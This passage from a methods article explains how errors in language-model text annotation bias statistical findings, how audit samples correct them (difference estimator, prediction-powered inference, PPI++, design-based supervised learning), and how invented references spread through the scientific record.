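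The other reason is that many results are close to the significance threshold, where a few changed labels can make a result significant or not. When the human labels gave a p-value near 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, since a p-value of 0.04 with one set of labels and 0.06 with the other counts as a wrong conclusion. In a follow-up test, the effects estimated from human and model labels differed significantly in only 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions.

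The number of possible models and prompts also makes deliberate abuse easy. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this share only to 69.7%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

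The study provides little evidence about thin context. The models received the text that the human coders had labeled, and the researchers removed texts on which coders disagreed, which probably removed many ambiguous ones. Most errors therefore probably came from misreading a text or interpreting a category differently from the coders. Missing information may explain some errors, since a single tweet may not reveal its author's ideology and a news article may not contain the facts needed to judge its accuracy. Both tasks were among the riskiest, but so was identifying how a text frames an issue, which requires no outside information. Models also had to choose one of the listed categories, so a guess caused by missing information looks like any other wrong label. To isolate the effect of thin context, a researcher could delete the decisive passage from some texts in one group and measure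 how much the result changes.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the error rates may be lower now. But errors turn into false associations in the same way regardless of the model's age.

### Twenty-one ways to use human labels

Baumann and colleagues also tested what researchers can do with a limited number of human labels. They compared three ways of choosing texts for people to label: at random, by picking texts where the model had low confidence, or with a program that predicts the model's errors. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's labels, or used them to correct the estimate. For approaches that used the model's labels, they also compared three ways of choosing the model, which brought the total to 21 approaches.

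Using only 100 human labels often protected best against false positives, which occurred at a rate of about 10%. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left the rate at 30% to 38%, because the few human labels hardly changed the dataset. Confidence-driven inference, a correction method, lowered the rate to about 5%, also with 100 human labels. However, the corrections missed more real effects than the uncorrected mixture did, and their rate of missed effects was up to 60 percentage points higher. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%. How the researchers chose the texts made little difference.

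The result for 100 labels is less impressive than it sounds, because differences are rarely significant in a sample that small. If a researcher labels 50 reports from each of the two groups of clinical trials, the standard error of the gap is 8 percentage points. The false gap in the model's labels would no longer mislead anyone, but the researcher would usually miss a real gap of 8 points too.

The result for 1,000 labels also depends on the datasets, many of which are small. The researchers included a dataset if the human sample made up no more than 70% of it, so in some cases the human labels were a large part of the data that defined the right answer. Human labels are still the only evidence of how the model's errors are distributed, so it makes sense to collect them before deciding how to use them.

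### Correcting an average with an audit sample

Let Yᵢ be the right value for document i and fᵢ the value from the model. Since Yᵢ = fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ), the average over all N documents is

average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

The researcher already knows the first term, because the model has labeled every document. The second is the model's average error with its sign reversed, and a random audit sample of n documents is enough to estimate it:

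corrected average = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ over all documents + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the audit sample

This estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the model is, because the average error in a random sample is correct in expectation. Survey statisticians have long used it under the name "difference estimator", as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues acknowledge in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

To correct the example of the clinical trials, suppose the researcher checks 200 random reports from each group. Among the well-known trials, 4 of the 200 have a false mark, so the average human-minus-model difference is −2.0 percentage points. Among the obscure trials, 17 do, which gives −8.5 points. The corrected shares are

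well-known: 21.6% − 2.0% = 19.6%

obscure: 29.6% − 8.5% = 21.1%

The gap shrinks from 8.0 to 1.5 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the standard error of each corrected share as

√(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

The formula assumes that the audit sample is separate from the N documents, so it slightly overstates the standard error here. It gives a standard error of 2.9 points for the gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 7 points, which includes zero, so the correction has removed the false finding.

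Without the model's labels, the same 400 human labels would give a standard error of 4.0 points. To reduce it to 2.9, the researcher would need about 370 human labels per group instead of 200. The model's labels are therefore useful, even though they gave the wrong answer by themselves.

Each group needs its own correction. If the researcher calculated one average error for all 2,000 reports and subtracted it from both shares, the gap would still be 8 points.

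A column with correct blanks needs another step, because a report that states no age has no value to average. The solution is to correct the total and the count separately. Suppose the model extracts 700 real ages that average 50 and invents 60 that average 40. The column adds up to 37,400 and averages 49.2. An audit of 200 of the 1,000 reports finds 12 invented ages, which add up to 480. Multiplying by five gives an estimated 60 invented ages with a total of 2,400, so the corrected average is

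(37,400 − 2,400)/(760 − 60) = 50

The auditors have to follow the same rule that applies to the column. If they enter an age from their own knowledge when the report gives none, the correction will leave the error in place.

### Correcting a regression

Prediction-powered inference extends this method to medians, regression coefficients and other statistics. In a linear regression, the researcher first regresses the model's labels on the explanatory variables for all the documents. The researcher then regresses the model's errors, f − Y, on the same variables in the audit sample and subtracts those coefficients from the first set. For the clinical trials, the coefficient for obscurity is 8.0 points in the first regression and 6.5 in the second, so the corrected coefficient is 1.5, the same as before.

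The method requires the audited and unaudited documents to come from the same population. The researcher also can't use the audit sample to train the model or adjust the prompt, since that would make the model look more accurate on the audited documents than on the rest.

Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, corrects each document's label before the regression. The researcher first trains a small statistical model on the human labels to predict the right label, g, from the language model's label and other information. Each document then receives a corrected label:

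Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

Here R is 1 if someone audited the document and 0 otherwise, and π is the document's chance of being audited. Suppose π is 10% and g is 0.3 for a document whose right label is 0. If nobody audits it, its corrected label is 0.3. If someone does, it is 0.3 + 10 × (0 − 0.3) = −2.7. Neither number makes sense as a label, but the average over many such documents is right, since 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−2.7) = 0. To avoid overfitting, the researcher predicts each document's label with a model trained on other documents.

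The key assumption is that the researcher knows each document's chance of being audited, π, and that π is above zero for every document. A random draw easily satisfies this. The assumption fails if auditors skip a type of document, such as scanned reports, or check only values that look suspicious. A researcher may check more obscure trials than famous ones, as long as the calculation uses the right π for each. The human labels must also be correct, but the language model's labels can have any pattern of errors.

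Egami and colleagues tested the method by estimating how common different categories were in sets of about 500 texts, using 100 human labels per set. The language model was flan-ul2, an older open model. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of each estimate in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy of model's labels | Error, model only | Error, human labels only | Error, corrected | Model-only 95% interval contained the truth |
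|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.6% |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67.2% |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.0% |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 17.4% |

On these four tasks, the intervals from the corrected estimates contained the truth 94% to 96% of the time, as they should. The correction also reduced the error compared with human labels alone, but only slightly when the model was poor. In a regression on 10,000 congressional bills, it reduced the error by 14% with GPT-3 and by 31% when the prompt included five examples.

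### The cost in precision

Corrected estimates are less precise than they would appear if the model's labels were treated as correct. They can even be less precise than estimates from human labels alone. When the model labels a large number of records, plain prediction-powered inference improves precision only if the model's errors vary less than the correct values do, which is often not the case for rare fields.

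In the sensor study, for example, only 2.8% of sensors had a reported price. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate that share for a large collection, using a model that finds every reported price but fills in 4.5% of the blanks. The correct labels have a variance of 0.027 and the model's errors have a variance of 0.042, so the corrected interval would be about 24% wider than one based only on the audited documents.

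A later version of the method, from *PPI++* (2023), reduces this problem by giving the model's labels a weight λ:

corrected average = average of Y in the audit sample + λ × (average of f over all documents − average of f in the audit sample)

The estimate uses only human labels when λ = 0 and is the plain correction when λ = 1. For a large collection, the best λ is the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. In the sensor price example, this is about 0.39, which makes the interval about 21% narrower than with human labels alone.

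The promise in *PPI++* that its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone holds only for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that researchers must estimate λ from the same small audit sample, which adds error. For normally distributed data, the method improves on human labels only if the correlation between human and model labels is above 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 for 20 audited documents and 0.10 for about 100, so it matters mainly for very small audits or poor model labels. Using the same audit sample to choose λ and calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the sample fixes this, but raises the required correlation for 100 documents to 0.14.

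*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free packages for these corrections, including ipd and dsl for R and ppi_py for Python. When planning an audit, researchers can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate how many human labels they need to detect an effect of a given size. This is better than checking a fixed share of the documents, such as the 5% to 10% suggested in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, because 5% of 1,000 reports is 50, which is too few to compare groups or study a rare field.

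### Correcting without human labels

An audit can be expensive, but using the majority vote of several models to label each document instead doesn't remove the bias, as Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. Voting can reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors may still be related to the variables in the analysis. If most models falsely mark the same obscure trials, the false gap will remain after the vote.

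One method combines labels from at least three models and estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. It works if the models' errors are independent after accounting for the correct label and measured features of the text, such as its difficulty. The models can therefore all do worse on difficult texts, as long as the measured features capture that difficulty.

This assumption is doubtful for unsupported values. Models learn from similar text, so they may fill a blank with the same typical value, such as SPSS for an article that names no software. Nothing in the article would explain the shared error. A researcher with more than three models can partly test the assumption. Egami and Shin also describe how to combine their method with a few human labels, which seems safer when blanks are common.

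### Keeping the model's probabilities

A label records which category the model chose, but not how close the choice was. A sentence with a 55% probability of being opinion and one with a 95% probability are both labeled "opinion". *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, November 2026) tested whether keeping the probabilities makes a corrected regression more precise.

GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3 32B gave a probability for every category for each text in three datasets: 3,575 news sentences, 2,974 online comments and 4,271 reports of protests. Each label was the category with the highest probability in the same response, so the comparison between labels and probabilities depended only on how much of the response was kept.

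The model's probabilities gave more accurate regression coefficients than its labels in only five of nine comparisons without human labels, but in all nine with a correction based on human labels. Using probabilities instead of the model's labels lowered the error by 3.4% to 20.8% when the correction was in the style of prediction-powered inference, and by 0.6% to 4.1% when it was in the style of design-based supervised learning. The second gain is smaller because that method already learns from the human labels how to use the model's output.

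The probabilities help because they contain information about how people would label the text. For example, among news sentences that a model labeled factual, more human coders agreed with the label when its probability was higher. In a simulation where the probabilities contained no information beyond the label, using them no longer gave an advantage.

Using probabilities modestly reduced the number of human judgments researchers needed, by 5.7% to 11.9% for the news sentences and 6.8% to 11.1% for the protests. For the online comments, the reduction at 150 labels ranged from almost nothing for Luna to 5.7% for Claude. But storing the probabilities takes few resources, and researchers cannot recover them later from the labels. For an extracted field, it makes sense to store the probability of "not reported" as well.

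The study also shows that a correction can make an estimate less accurate. On the protest data, regressions on Claude's uncorrected probabilities had a typical error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 after the better of the two corrections and 5.2 for human labels alone. Claude's bias on this data was smaller than the random error that 450 human labels added. On the news sentences, uncorrected probabilities from Qwen3 had an error of 16.8 points, and the same correction lowered it to 11.3. A researcher can't tell which case applies without human labels, and the uncorrected estimate has no valid confidence interval.

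### Invented references in the scientific record

These corrections fix a statistic but leave the wrong values in the dataset. If the dataset becomes a public record, other people will use individual entries that nobody has corrected. References in scientific papers are the best-documented case.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review) and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. Software searched for each reference's title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar.

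A reference whose title can't be found in databases may still be real, because databases are incomplete and software misreads some titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the share of missing titles had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. Like the audit correction, this comparison removes the measurement's average error but doesn't identify which entries are wrong.

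| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share of invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine, published papers | 0.27% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. In August, almost two thirds of the monthly total came from PubMed Central, so reviewed papers are affected too. The evidence linking the rise to language models is indirect but good. The rise was steepest from mid-2024, and rates were higher in fields and papers whose wording suggested more use of AI.

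Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were missing from the databases rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half missing rose by 0.1 points. Spot checks have difficulty catching so few errors. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

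Invented references also tend to name people who are already well known. When the author names in an invented reference matched real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. A study that used the invented references to measure scientific influence would therefore overstate the influence of prominent researchers.

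Existing checks remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which isn't designed to check references. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Agreement between models is a useful test of whether a reference is real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 references from ten models and found that requiring at least three models to give the same reference raised the share of real ones from 16.5% to 95.6%. Models seldom invent the same title because there are so many possible titles, but they are much more likely to make the same guess when a field has few plausible values. The study also found no formal references in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any, so asking for citations leads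 models to supply them, just as a required field in an extraction form leads them to supply a value.

The study of 2.5 million papers detects only titles that don't exist, so it misses real papers cited for claims they don't make, an error Zhao and colleagues believe is more common. It can also miss invented references that have spread. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these entries correspond to no real publication. The researchers counted a title as real if several papers cited it, so an invented reference that enough authors copied would pass their check, and also that of anyone who searched for the title.
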